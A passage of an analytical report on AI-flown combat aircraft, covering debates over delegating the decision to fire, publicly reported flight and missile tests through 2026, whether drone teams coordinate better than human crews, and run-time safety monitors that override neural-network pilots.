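The best reply is that a hurried approval gives investigators someone to blame without adding any judgement. The commander who set the limits an hour earlier had time to think, and may deserve more responsibility than a pilot who had ten seconds. This is a good answer to the argument from accountability, but not to Gallego's concern about how readily governments use force. However, unmanned aircraft already lower the risk to the side that sends them, whoever approves the shots.

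The main arguments for delegating the decision to fire concern time and unreliable links. If a person must approve every shot, a drone that loses its link cannot fire at a new target, so an opponent can disarm it by jamming. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also argues that US policy must account for the new capabilities its adversaries will introduce. People would still exercise judgement under delegation, but they would do so beforehand, when they decide where, when and against what the aircraft may fire. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, is not very worried about a new version of it, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Even so, he wants Congress to write into law the central role of people in decisions to use force.

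The most serious objection to delegation is that people have to set the limits before they know the facts. An airliner that has strayed off its route or a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed may fall within those limits. If hundreds of aircraft carry the same software, one fault could also cause the same wrong shot in several places before anyone could step in. Pilots make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one at once. Rounds's argument also has no obvious stopping point, since each side could widen its limits in response to the other.

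In most long-range fights, a reasonable compromise is for a pilot to confirm that one particular track is hostile and approve an attack on it, then let the software choose when to fire. Identification can often begin early enough to allow this. This doesn't help a drone that loses its link before anyone has identified the target. Some drones will be lost if they hold fire in that situation, but an air force can accept that risk more easily than it could with a crewed fighter because no crew is aboard. The choice is much harder when the drone is protecting a crewed fighter, because the pilot may die if the drone doesn't shoot.

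## What has been flown by the end of 2026

By December 2026, AI software had flown full-size fighters, unmanned combat aircraft had launched missiles on a person's order, and pairs of drones had practised tactics together. Nobody had publicly combined all three in one fight against an opponent who was trying to win. Most tests mix real equipment with simulation, for example a real missile and a target that exists only as data. What a flight proves depends on which parts were real and how much the people in charge left to the software.

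### Fleet F-16s flown by AI

In early July 2026 a test pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in an F-16, handed control to AI software and later took it back to land. Aerospace America reports that this was the first autonomous flight of DARPA's AIR programme. The aircraft carried the VENOM kit, which automates an F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software, according to DARPA (2026). The pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control.

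DARPA's announcement mentions no opponent or tactics. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that the flights "advance the infrastructure" for autonomous air combat, which seems a fair description. The flights showed that a standard fighter can take commands from an AI agent. Earlier agents flew the X-62A, but only one exists, so two could never fly as a pair.

The bigger change is in the information the software will have. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents aboard the X-62A had "perfect" information, whereas those on the VENOM aircraft must use the same sensors and communications as every other F-16 in the fleet. If the radar loses track of the red aircraft in a turn, the agent will be missing the same information a pilot would. Missiles will be simulated, but with the fleet's own *flyout models*, which calculate a missile's path after launch.

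In April 2026 the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept a real aircraft, as Kohler describes. Valpiani therefore slightly overstates the contrast with earlier AI combat research by DARPA and the Air Force in saying that all of it used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot experiences. But the X-62A's agent had to handle only one sensor and one target. An F-16 in service also has a radar, a warning receiver and a data link, and their data will sometimes conflict.

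The planned tests follow the order in which human pilots train. They progress from basic flying to dogfights, then to one-against-one fights that start farther and farther apart, until the two aircraft are beyond visual range. Two-against-two fights follow, then four-against-four. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare. Valpiani says a new pilot needs perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four against four. Part of the difficulty is the number of hostile pairs, which rises from one in one against one to four in two against two and 16 in four against four. Each side's four aircraft also form six friendly pairs that have to keep clear of each other and avoid wasting missiles on the same target.

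Testing teams of four agents will be slow, because each test needs four F-16s in the air at once, each with a pilot aboard, and only a handful of F-16s have the kit. DARPA has put more than $132 million into AIR, and the kit took just over three years to develop. In the meantime, the agents trained through thousands of hours of simulation, and live flights can only ever test a small sample of what they learned. Outsiders can't easily compare these agents with the ones in published research, because DARPA declined to say which contractors developed them. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* says that AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range, and describes combat beyond visual range as the next step.

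### Missiles fired at digital targets

The CCA prototypes have progressed further with weapons than with tactics. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 (AMRAAM), an American radar-guided missile, over the Mojave Desert. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target was digital, meaning that the target aircraft existed only as data. A human operator made the decision to fire.

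General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2026) that after launch the missile "was tracking the target," but he would not give details, citing security. The target existed only as data, so the missile's radar could not have received an echo from it. He probably meant that the missile was steering by target positions supplied to it, as it does during the support phase of a long-range shot. If so, the test covered the steps from the operator's consent to the missile's guided flight, but not the final stage, in which the missile's own seeker has to find an aircraft that may be turning hard or using decoys.

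Anduril called the shot an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike". That could mean the operator was out of direct radio range of the aircraft, or that the target was supposed to be over the horizon. The first would matter more for autonomy, because the operator's consent would have to go through a relay or satellite and would arrive later.

The U.S. Air Force had worked up to the launch in stages, according to its announcement. The YFQ-44A first carried an inert missile so that engineers could check its handling. They then used a simulated environment to test the data link between aircraft and missile and whether the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. This order was sensible because each step removed a possible cause of failure in the next. The stages tested the connection between aircraft and weapon, so an aircraft could pass all of them even if its software could not judge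 when to shoot.

The YFQ-42A was the second CCA to fire a missile, in a test the Air Force announced on 30 November. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reports that the launch took place over the Navy's China Lake range earlier that month. The target was again digital. The YFQ-42A carried the missile inside its body, while the YFQ-44A has no weapons bay and carries missiles under its wings. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, points out that internal carriage keeps the aircraft's radar signature small and expects this to be a strong selling point.

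It may also complicate the plan to run the same mission autonomy on both aircraft. An aircraft that is harder to detect can get closer to the enemy undetected before it fires, so the best tactics for the YFQ-42A may be too risky for the YFQ-44A. In Sun and Tan's simulations, a well-matched flight controller let one policy fly several types of fighter, but a controller can't correct a policy based on the wrong detection range for the aircraft.

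Neither launch provides evidence about kill probability, because there was nothing to hit. Even against a real target, one success would be weak evidence, since a missile that fails half the time has an even chance of working on its first shot.

### From flying alongside to flying together

By mid-September 2026 both the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A had flown near crewed fighters. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teamwork between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A week later, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) also described real teaming trials as still to come. (The Y marks a prototype, and recent sources often drop it.) Two aircraft can fly side by side without either affecting what the other does, but such flights are a necessary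 step towards teaming because a fighter pilot has to trust that the drone will keep its distance.

The Air Force also planned to bring CCAs into a large exercise, Emerald Flag, for the first time. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. A large exercise is harder than a test flight because many more friendly aircraft are present, their radios compete for the same frequencies, and the schedule is not built around the drone. Because the announcement came before the exercise, it is evidence only of what the Air Force wanted to learn.

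In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in flight. On 26 October, two of Anduril's aircraft flew coordinated air combat manoeuvres over the Nevada test range using Shield AI's Hivemind, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that this was the first "multi-ship" CCA formation and that the aircraft carried out counter-air tactics beyond visual range.

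This is the closest CCAs have publicly come to fighting as a team, but "tactics" could mean that the two aircraft shared their tracks, divided the targets between them and changed the plan when an opponent turned, or that they flew two halves of a manoeuvre planned on the ground. The two cases could look identical from a chase aircraft. One way to tell them apart would be to give one drone a track on an opponent that appears late, see whether the other responds, and then repeat the run with the link between the drones switched off.

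The claim that Hivemind flew the formation comes from Shield AI (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). The company is competing to become the main supplier of CCA mission autonomy, so it has a strong incentive to describe the flight favourably. That is a reason to ask how many attempts were made, how the opponents behaved and when a person stepped in, though not to doubt that the flight took place.

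### The US Navy's target drones

The same software, Hivemind, had already flown two jet drones in a simulated fight ten months earlier. The US Navy used the BQM-177A, a fast target drone that normally imitates anti-ship cruise missiles in fleet training. In the first test, on 5 August 2025, Hivemind controlled the aircraft and demonstrated some elements of autonomy, Janes reports. On 11 December two of the drones flew the simulated fight off the Californian coast.

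NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a flight in which a virtual F/A-18, acting as mission lead, ordered the two real drones to defend patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, Hivemind chose a response that followed the orders, and the drones carried it out. Shield AI, which calls the flight "a key engineering milestone", says the drones coordinated their defence (Shield AI, 2026).

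Mixing real and simulated aircraft lets engineers place an enemy wherever they like and repeat the same attack without risking a collision, while the software still has to cope with wind, fuel and the delays of real radio links. But someone has to decide what the drones know about a simulated enemy. If the simulation gives the drones the enemy's exact position, the test skips most of the problem of building a shared picture.

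A Navy official called the flight the first in which a fully autonomous aircraft carried out a mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator". The phrase refers to the aircraft's distance from its operator, not from an opponent, so the flight did not test long-range missile combat.

The October flight was new more for its aircraft than for their behaviour, compared with the December flight. The Air Force flew two aircraft of a type it is buying, whereas the Navy flew two cheap substitutes. The Navy says its approach speeds up testing, and the first sixteen months of work seem to support this. But the BQM-177A was built as a target, and tactics that work for it would have to be tested again on an aircraft with a fighter's sensors and weapons.

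### Tests in other countries

A year before DARPA's first VENOM flight, the Swedish company Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter under the control of Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, with a safety pilot aboard. They made three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The companies said that Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in fights beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D, and the testers varied the starting distances and speeds.

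This is the closest published test to a realistic one-against-one fight at long range, because both aircraft were real and the software had to use a fighter's own systems. However, no missile was fired, and the account comes from the two companies that made the aircraft and the software. They did not publish a score, so their announcement does little to show whether the agent ever reached a firing position before its opponent.

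Turkey and Australia have gone further than the United States with live weapons, because their missile tests destroyed real targets. Rogoway nevertheless groups these tests with the American ones as "similar". In November 2025 Turkey's Kızılelma, a jet-powered unmanned combat aircraft made by Baykar, shot down a target drone with a radar-guided missile. Baykar said the aircraft had found and tracked the target with its own radar. The shot tested the missile's seeker, fuse and guidance, which a test with an inert missile and a digital target cannot do. It does not show how much the software decided, since a crew on the ground could have chosen every step up to the launch.

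Australia's test in December 2025 is more informative about teamwork. According to Boeing, which makes the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a crewed F/A-18F tracked a jet-powered target and shared the data with an MQ-28 and an E-7A radar aircraft. Acting on that track, the MQ-28 moved to a better position and, after an operator aboard the E-7A authorised the attack, destroyed the target with an AIM-120. The three aircraft divided the work of detecting, approving and shooting, though against a target that could not fire back.

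In an earlier Australian trial, one operator aboard an E-7A controlled two MQ-28s in flight and a simulated third on a mission against an airborne target, according to UAS Vision's *Boeing, RAAF Demonstrate MQ-28 Teaming with E-7A Wedgetail*. No fighter pilot is publicly known to have controlled that many drones. But the E-7A is a converted airliner whose operators sit at consoles while someone else flies, so the operator can give nearly all of their attention to the drones, which a fighter pilot cannot do.

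In Norway, Shield AI tested Hivemind on an Airbus DT25 target drone as a possible defence against other drones. The company said the aircraft autonomously tracked an adversary aircraft in "permissive and degraded environments", Defense Daily reported. Shield AI also said that fitting the software had taken less than three months. "Degraded" might mean anything from a weak satellite signal to heavy jamming.

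There is little public evidence from China, which may reflect secrecy as much as limited progress. In 2023 researchers at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre reported a dogfight between two small real drones, one controlled by AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI won in about 90 seconds. The result is better evidence of the weakness of remote control in a turning fight than of how the software would do against a pilot in a cockpit. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released video of a GJ-11, a stealthy unmanned combat aircraft, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. The video confirms that the two can fly in formation, but it cannot show who or what was directing the GJ-11.

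### Coordinated drones in Ukraine

Coordinated groups of drones have been used in combat in Ukraine, mostly against forces on the ground. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. A typical group had three drones, one to observe and two to drop bombs. People chose the target area, and the drones coordinated the timing of their attacks. The count is the unit's own, and the article gives no comparison with ordinary drones, so it doesn't show how much the coordination helped.

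Ukraine also uses large numbers of interceptor drones against Russian attack drones. This is air-to-air combat of a sort, and it has happened far more often than anything else in this section. Usually one person steers one interceptor through a video link, and on some models software takes over for the last few seconds. The targets mostly fly steadily towards a place on the ground and seldom shoot back. Homing on such a target requires good vision software and fast, cheap aircraft, but few of the decisions that a reusable fighter has to make.

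Companies have announced capabilities beyond those documented in use. A notice in Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reports that the Ukrainian firm Yartura has presented an interceptor that can reach 450 kilometres per hour and automatically attacks again if it misses. If this feature works, it moves one more decision from the operator to the software.

The Oklahoma test combined several Hornet drones, made by the European company Destinus, with a V-BAT, a slower drone that takes off vertically. The V-BAT passed messages between the ground station and the Hornets, serving as the kind of high-flying relay that Joshi and colleagues recommend for mixed groups. Operators loaded the mission before launch and sent changes during the flight, and Hivemind adjusted the paths of the whole formation without anyone steering individual aircraft.

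Defence Blog concludes that the ratio of operators to aircraft will change permanently once such teaming becomes routine. That may be right, but the test provides little evidence for it. The published account describes no opponent. It explains how a relay could help against jamming, but doesn't report that anyone jammed the links. Losing the V-BAT would presumably have been a harder test for the group than any change of plan. According to UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities*, the Hornet can also be used against other drones, but Defence Blog does not describe it intercepting anything in Oklahoma.

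Ukraine sent more than 400 drones into Russia in one night in June 2026, according to Defence Blog. A raid of that size is not evidence of coordination between drones, because planners can produce it by giving each drone its own route and arrival time. The defenders have to deal with all the drones at once, but no drone needs any information about the others.

### What has and has not been shown

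The table covers public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Ability | What has flown | What has not been publicly shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a fighter in combat manoeuvres | AI agents on the X-62A and the Gripen E, with pilots aboard | A win rate against human pilots in real aircraft |
| Using real sensors | An infrared intercept of a T-38; Gripen E fights beyond visual range | Finding an opponent who hides, jams or deceives |
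| Launching missiles | CCA shots at digital targets; Turkish and Australian hits on target drones | A hit on an aircraft that is fighting back |
| Acting as a pair | Two BQM-177As against simulated aircraft; two FQ-44As using long-range tactics | Two against two with real opponents and published results |
| Acting as a larger team | Small drones in Oklahoma, with no reported opponent | Four against four, which AIR plans as its last step |
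| Taking orders from a crewed aircraft | One CCA under an F-22 pilot; two real MQ-28s and a digital one under an E-7A operator | One fighter pilot directing several CCAs during a fight |
| Fighting in a war | Small coordinated groups against ground targets in Ukraine; interceptors, mostly steered one by one | Reusable unmanned combat aircraft fighting crewed fighters |

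## Whether a group of machines can coordinate better than human crews

Software can almost certainly produce a shared plan faster than human crews can agree on one, but nobody seems to have published a fair test of whether this makes a group of machines work better as a team. In the experiments that come closest, one side also had more aircraft or better information.

A fair test would give both sides the same number of identical aircraft, with the same sensors, weapons and rules about who may fire. Software would make the decisions on one side and human crews on the other. The software would also have to avoid turns that a pilot could not endure. Even then, the software might win only because each of its aircraft flew better. To isolate the effect of coordination, each side would have to fight the same opponent twice, once as a team and once as individual aircraft that exchange no information.

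Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software wins 60% of its fights when its aircraft fight individually and 70% when they fight as a team, while human crews win 45% and 65%. The software wins more often in both cases, but teamwork raises the crews' win rate by 20 percentage points and the software's by only 10.

Companies tend to describe these effects together. In *Beyond the Airframe*, Bradley (2026), a former F-16 pilot now at Shield AI, describes future teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that overwhelm an adversary with "mass, tempo, and decision advantage". Mass means having more aircraft, which helps regardless of how they coordinate.

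### Four software-flown aircraft against one expert

The closest thing to a direct comparison between groups of machines and human crews is *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016). It describes ALPHA, a program that flew groups of fighters in a US Air Force simulator. ALPHA used *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement such as "the enemy is far away" can be partly true. A second program tuned ALPHA's rules over many simulated fights.

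ALPHA flew four red aircraft against two blue ones, starting 54 nautical miles (100 kilometres) apart. All the aircraft had the same flight performance, but blue had longer-range missiles, twice as many missiles per aircraft, and support from a radar aircraft. ALPHA had only its own noisy sensors and no information on how many opponents it faced. Gene Lee, a retired colonel and graduate of the Air Force's fighter weapons school, controlled the blue side. He had easily beaten the program that the Air Force's laboratory used before. In repeated attempts, he never scored a kill against ALPHA, and it shot him down every time.

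This was an impressive result for software that ran on a cheap desktop computer, but it reveals little about human teamwork because one man controlled both blue aircraft. ALPHA also had twice as many aircraft. Lee, a co-author of the paper, had helped develop ALPHA's tactics. The paper does not report the number of fights.

Other tests against people, such as the AlphaDogfight Trials, matched one aircraft against another. Dantas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they hoped to compare their agent with a real pilot, but in their 2026 summary the pilots only review recordings. The Swiss researchers tested their ten-aircraft teams against other software. DARPA plans to reach four against four in real aircraft under its AIR programme, which could provide a comparison if DARPA includes flights by human crews and publishes the scores.

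### Faster reactions and wider attention

Ernest and Cohen put a person's visual reaction time at 0.15 to 0.30 seconds. ALPHA could take in all its sensor data and revise the plan for four aircraft every 6.5 milliseconds. In 0.3 seconds, the gap between two fighters flying toward each other, each at 300 metres per second, shrinks by 180 metres. That can decide a gun fight but hardly matters at 50 kilometres.

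At long range, the larger saving is the time spent agreeing on a plan. If a pilot needs three seconds to describe a plan over the radio and the wingman needs two to confirm it, the opponents come 3 kilometres closer during those five seconds. Computers with a working link can exchange the same plan in a fraction of a second.

Faster decisions help a group of drones only if the drones and their weapons can act on them quickly. An aircraft takes seconds to turn, and a missile may take 40 seconds to reach its target. If a person has to approve every shot, the group also can't fire faster than that person can decide.

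Software can also check every track on every cycle. ALPHA used more than 150 inputs in its four-against-two fight. In laboratory experiments, people can usually follow only four or five identical moving objects by eye. Pilots are less limited than this suggests, because their displays label and store the tracks and their wingmen can each watch part of the sky. The limit was a bigger handicap for Lee, who had to manage two aircraft against four opponents.

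A policy also cannot respond to anything its designers left out of its inputs. For example, each Swiss commander has data on only one friendly aircraft, and an aircraft in ACE-MAPPO has none on its wingman. A human pilot with an ordinary tactical display would see more than either. Machines have an advantage in attention in principle, but much of the published research does not use it.

### Knowing what a teammate will do

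Good human crews coordinate some of their moves without talking. In *What we got Here, is a Failure to Coordinate*, Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris distinguish explicit coordination, which uses communication, from implicit coordination, which relies on shared awareness of the situation. In a related study, *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, 39 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots fought in flights of four against an enemy formation. More accurate team awareness went with better performance in some areas. The relationship was strong but curved, so equal gains in awareness did not always go with equal gains in performance.

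Software could take implicit coordination further. If four aircraft carry the same policy and the same list of tracks, each can calculate what all four should do and carry out its own part without exchanging messages. Human wingmen can only estimate what the others will do, even after years of flying together.

The calculation fails when the lists differ. Suppose two aircraft each have an independent 10% chance of a track error that makes that aircraft swap the two targets. They attack the same target whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. A short message would catch most of these mistakes, but then the aircraft need a link again. Many learned policies also choose their actions partly at random, so an aircraft with an exact copy of another's policy can't predict the other's choice unless both use the same random numbers.

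One of ALPHA's tactics shows how much a well-timed partner can add. Two of its aircraft approached blue from wide angles on opposite sides. The first fired from a distance at which blue could escape, but only by turning away from it. The second then fired two missiles. Its launch computer calculated that blue could easily evade them, because it did not account for the first missile cutting off blue's best escape route. The usual target-assignment formula would also miss this effect, since it treats each shot as independent.

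Human flights also attack from two sides, so the tactic is evidence of good coordination but not of better coordination than a crew's. The drones' advantage may also shrink when they fly with people, as CCAs are meant to. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* lists what such a team needs: members must share common knowledge and be able to predict, redirect, or help one another. It identifies implicit coordination as the main gap. A drone that can predict its copies exactly may still be poor at predicting what a pilot flying with it will do next.

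### Risking an aircraft and copying a skill

A group may do better if one aircraft draws fire while the others get into position. Commanders are reluctant to give a crew this role, but they can assign it to a drone. Ernest and Cohen suggest that aircraft flown by ALPHA could take the risky roles in a mixed squadron and leave the safer ones to people.

The ALPHA experiment did not test the benefit of being willing to lose aircraft. ALPHA's training score fell whenever one of its aircraft was in danger, so the program learned to win while staying safe. A willingness to lose aircraft also has to come from the reward, and if the designers set the penalty for a loss too low, the group will waste aircraft. This willingness is mainly an advantage of having no pilot aboard, since a person could also send the same drone forward as bait, or send a cheap decoy with no tactics.

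A stronger argument for machines is that their skill can be copied. General Valpiani told Aerospace America that a new pilot takes perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four-against-four combat. Once developers have trained a policy, they can load it onto every suitable aircraft, and the air force keeps the skill when an aircraft is shot down. Dantas and colleagues trained the policy that flew both of their blue aircraft in just over six hours. That isn't equivalent to a year of pilot training, because the simulated fights were much simpler than real ones, and testing a new policy may take far longer than training it. But an air force that loses half its experienced pilots in the first month of a war can't replace them in time, whereas it needs only new aircraft to carry the same software. Copying therefore improves the group's average standard over a long war, even if the machines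 don't beat the best crews in any one fight.

### How much numbers matter

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War why a larger force can have an advantage out of proportion to its size. Suppose sides A and B have equally good aircraft, and each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of opponents shooting at it:

dA/dt = −k · B and dB/dt = −k · A

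A² and B² then both fall at the rate 2kAB, so the difference between them stays constant. This result is called the *square law*. If ten aircraft fight seven until all seven are destroyed, the larger side has √(100 − 49), or about 7, aircraft left, a loss of about three.

The square law assumes that every aircraft can engage and that it switches to a new target as soon as the old one is destroyed. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) explains that a different law applies when each side knows only roughly where its opponents are. In that law's simplest form, the difference between the two sides' numbers stays constant as they take losses, rather than the difference between the squares of those numbers. Poor coordination can reduce the larger side's advantage even further, as these cases show.

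| Ten against seven | Left of the ten |
|---|---|
| Every aircraft engages and shifts fire | √(100 − 49) ≈ 7 |
| Both sides know only roughly where the other is | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Half of the ten's shots are wasted on targets already destroyed | √((½ · 100 − 49) / ½) ≈ 1.4 |
| A broken link makes the ten fight as two groups of five, one after the other | 1 |

In the last case, the seven destroy the first five and have √(49 − 25), or 4.9, left. The second five then destroy the remaining 4.9 and have √(25 − 24), or 1, left.

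In the third case, seven aircraft that waste no shots can almost hold ten to a draw if the ten waste half of theirs. If coordination software removed that waste entirely, it would be worth about three extra aircraft here. But numbers matter more than quality in this model, because doubling the number of aircraft helps as much as making each one four times as effective. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* gives the example of 20 aircraft against 10. About 17 of the 20 survive if the aircraft are equal, and 14 still survive if the smaller side's aircraft are twice as good. By the same arithmetic, each of Lee's two aircraft would have had to be four times as effective as each of ALPHA's four to draw.

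Losses in real air combat, including the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War, do not fit the square law, perhaps because many aircraft in a large fight never get to shoot. Modern fighters also carry only a few missiles, so they cannot keep firing at a steady rate. The law helps show how coordination and numbers interact, but it can't predict who will win.

Team size can also raise the win rate without any teamwork. In an earlier simulation by Selmonaj and colleagues, the trained aircraft did better as the teams grew. The researchers thought this might be because losing one aircraft out of two is much worse than losing one out of five. Luck also matters less in larger teams. If each aircraft fights a separate duel and has a 60% chance of winning, a team of five will win at least three duels 68% of the time without its aircraft helping each other. An experiment can rule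 out these effects by keeping team sizes fixed and removing each aircraft's information about its teammates.

### What team games add

The strongest evidence that copies of one policy can beat a good human team comes from a video game. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 at Dota 2, in which teams of five fight for control of a map. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. OpenAI Five used five copies of one network, each controlling one character. The copies sent each other no messages, and during training OpenAI gradually shifted the reward from individual success towards team success.

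The copies had help that a fighter pilot lacks. The game gave them thousands of exact numbers, including distances and health, which the human players had to read from a screen. Each copy also received nearly everything its teammates could detect, as if it had a perfect data link. The matches used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and training took the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. OpenAI had limited the software's reaction time to about a fifth of a second, close to a person's, so speed alone probably does not explain the wins. The result makes it plausible that machines could coordinate better in combat if they share good information about the situation and have practised against opponents similar to those they meet.

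DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II the same year, is often cited alongside it but is less relevant because neither side had a team. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but a single network commanded the whole army against one person. Early versions could also observe all the visible parts of the map at once, while people had to move a camera. DeepMind later made the software use a camera too and limited how fast it could act.

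### Wargames of CCAs

Military planners have mostly studied CCAs in wargames, in which people play both sides. The best-known series comes from the Mitchell Institute, part of the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), which campaigns for American air power. In a July 2023 wargame, three teams used CCAs as sensors, decoys, jammers and weapon launchers against China's air defences, according to Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* (2024). The exercise suggested that cheaper drones were the better choice.

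The drones made China use up large numbers of missiles, according to *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War* in AFA's Air & Space Forces Magazine. They were most valuable when they supplemented the crewed aircraft already planned and could also operate independently of them. The Mitchell Institute's *The Need For CCAs for Disruptive Air Warfare* (2024) calls them "essential force multipliers". The Aviationist's *Wargame Shows How CCAs Could Take On China* (2025) describes a second exercise in 2024, in which teams from the Air Force and industry used the drones to harass Chinese forces and overwhelm them with targets. A third exercise covered logistics.

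These exercises are reasonable evidence that many cheap aircraft would complicate an enemy's defence. They did not test machine coordination, because people at a table decided what the drones did and the exercise had to assume that software could do the same. The conclusions also suit the sponsor. The Mitchell Institute's *Logistics While Under Attack Key to a CCA Force Design* (2025) starts from the view that the Air Force has too few fighters, with only 120 combat-ready F-22s. Advice to buy drones as well as crewed aircraft leaves neither programme worse off.

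Other institutes have asked different questions. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that accepts donations from defence companies, uses scenarios to compare ways for people to command CCAs, weighing a quick response in the fight against effectiveness across the whole operation. RAND, which does much of its research for the US military, ran a wargame with AI-enabled vehicles, but it was about ground combat. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) concluded in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* that such games can help operators and engineers decide what the AI should be able to do. That is probably the right use for them, since measuring how well software coordinates requires running it.

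### When every aircraft makes the same mistake

Running the same policy on every aircraft makes teammates predictable, but it also gives them the same faults. Suppose an unfamiliar situation leads a pilot, or a policy, to the wrong decision one time in ten. If four pilots judge it independently, all four will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If four copies of a policy receive the same data, all four will be wrong once in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same, 0.4 per group of four, but at least one of the human pilots will nearly always decide correctly.

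Real pilots are less independent than this. They learn the same tactics, attend the same briefing and follow a leader. Crewed aircraft also share software. In February 2007, a group of F-22s flying from Hawaii to Japan crossed the International Date Line, and a software fault disabled their navigation systems at about the same time. The pilots turned back and followed their tanker aircraft to Hawaii. A drone could have done the same only if someone had programmed that option beforehand or if its software could have generated that plan itself.

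Developers can reduce shared failures by putting different policies on different aircraft. But then each aircraft can no longer predict exactly what the others will do, and separately trained policies may behave in incompatible ways. Each aircraft could carry copies of its teammates' policies and use them to calculate their moves, but developers would then have to train and test all the policies together. The best amount of variety depends on how often the group encounters new situations, which is hard to know before a war.

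Some software can already adjust during a fight. If opponents keep evading its missiles, ALPHA changes the distance from which it fires, and if their missiles turn out better than expected, it becomes more cautious. Its designers anticipated both situations. People can respond to situations that nobody anticipated, and can explain a new idea to a wingman in a sentence. However, they may have only seconds to think of it, and they can freeze or misunderstand each other. General-purpose AI models can also reason about unfamiliar problems, so people may not remain better at improvising, but such a model would have to work quickly and reliably on board an aircraft.

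For now, a pilot flying with the drones could supply some of the missing judgement. But the pilot first has to notice that something is wrong, and when four drones choose the same target, the pilot may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

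## How reliability is enforced in flight and tested beforehand

Nobody can prove by inspecting a large neural network that it will never fly an aircraft into the ground, so air forces rely on a safety monitor and testing instead. The monitor is a separate program that overrides or corrects the network when the aircraft nears a safety limit in flight. Testers try the network many times beforehand, in simulators and in the air, to estimate how often it will fail. A monitor works well against dangers that instruments can measure, such as low altitude. Air forces have to rely much more on testing to guard against bad judgement, such as choosing the wrong target, but realistic tests of air combat are scarce.

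### From ground-collision avoidance to a gradual correction

Engineers call the monitor *run-time assurance*. F-16s already carry one, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain ahead, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) notes that flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and that a hard turn can leave a pilot unconscious or disoriented. The system helps in either case because it doesn't need to determine why the aircraft is descending, so it can also protect an aircraft flown by a neural network. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the recovery maneuver, which are far simpler than the neural network.

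A monitor that takes over completely ends whatever the aircraft was doing, which could put it at a disadvantage in a fight. Singletary and colleagues built *Guardrails*, a system that takes control gradually instead. It needs a set of limits, a simple model of how the aircraft moves, and a *backup manoeuvre* that returns the aircraft to a safe condition.

For most of the tests on the X-62A, the backup was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. Staying level keeps the aircraft away from the height limits, and turning keeps it from crossing a boundary. The speed V and the bank angle φ determine how much room the turn takes and how hard it presses the pilot into the seat:

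radius = V² / (g · tan φ)  and  load = 1 / cos φ

At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, an aircraft's turn radius is 2.4 kilometres and the load is twice gravity (2 g). An aircraft flying straight at a boundary 2 kilometres ahead has not broken any limit, but this turn would no longer keep it inside the boundary. The *safe set* therefore contains only positions from which the backup would still work. A 75-degree bank would cut the radius to 1.1 kilometres, at a load of 3.9 g.

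Guardrails finds out whether the aircraft is in the safe set by prediction. It repeatedly simulates the backup from the current position over the next T seconds and calculates the smallest margin:

m = min( h_b(x_T), smallest h(x_t) for t from 0 to T )

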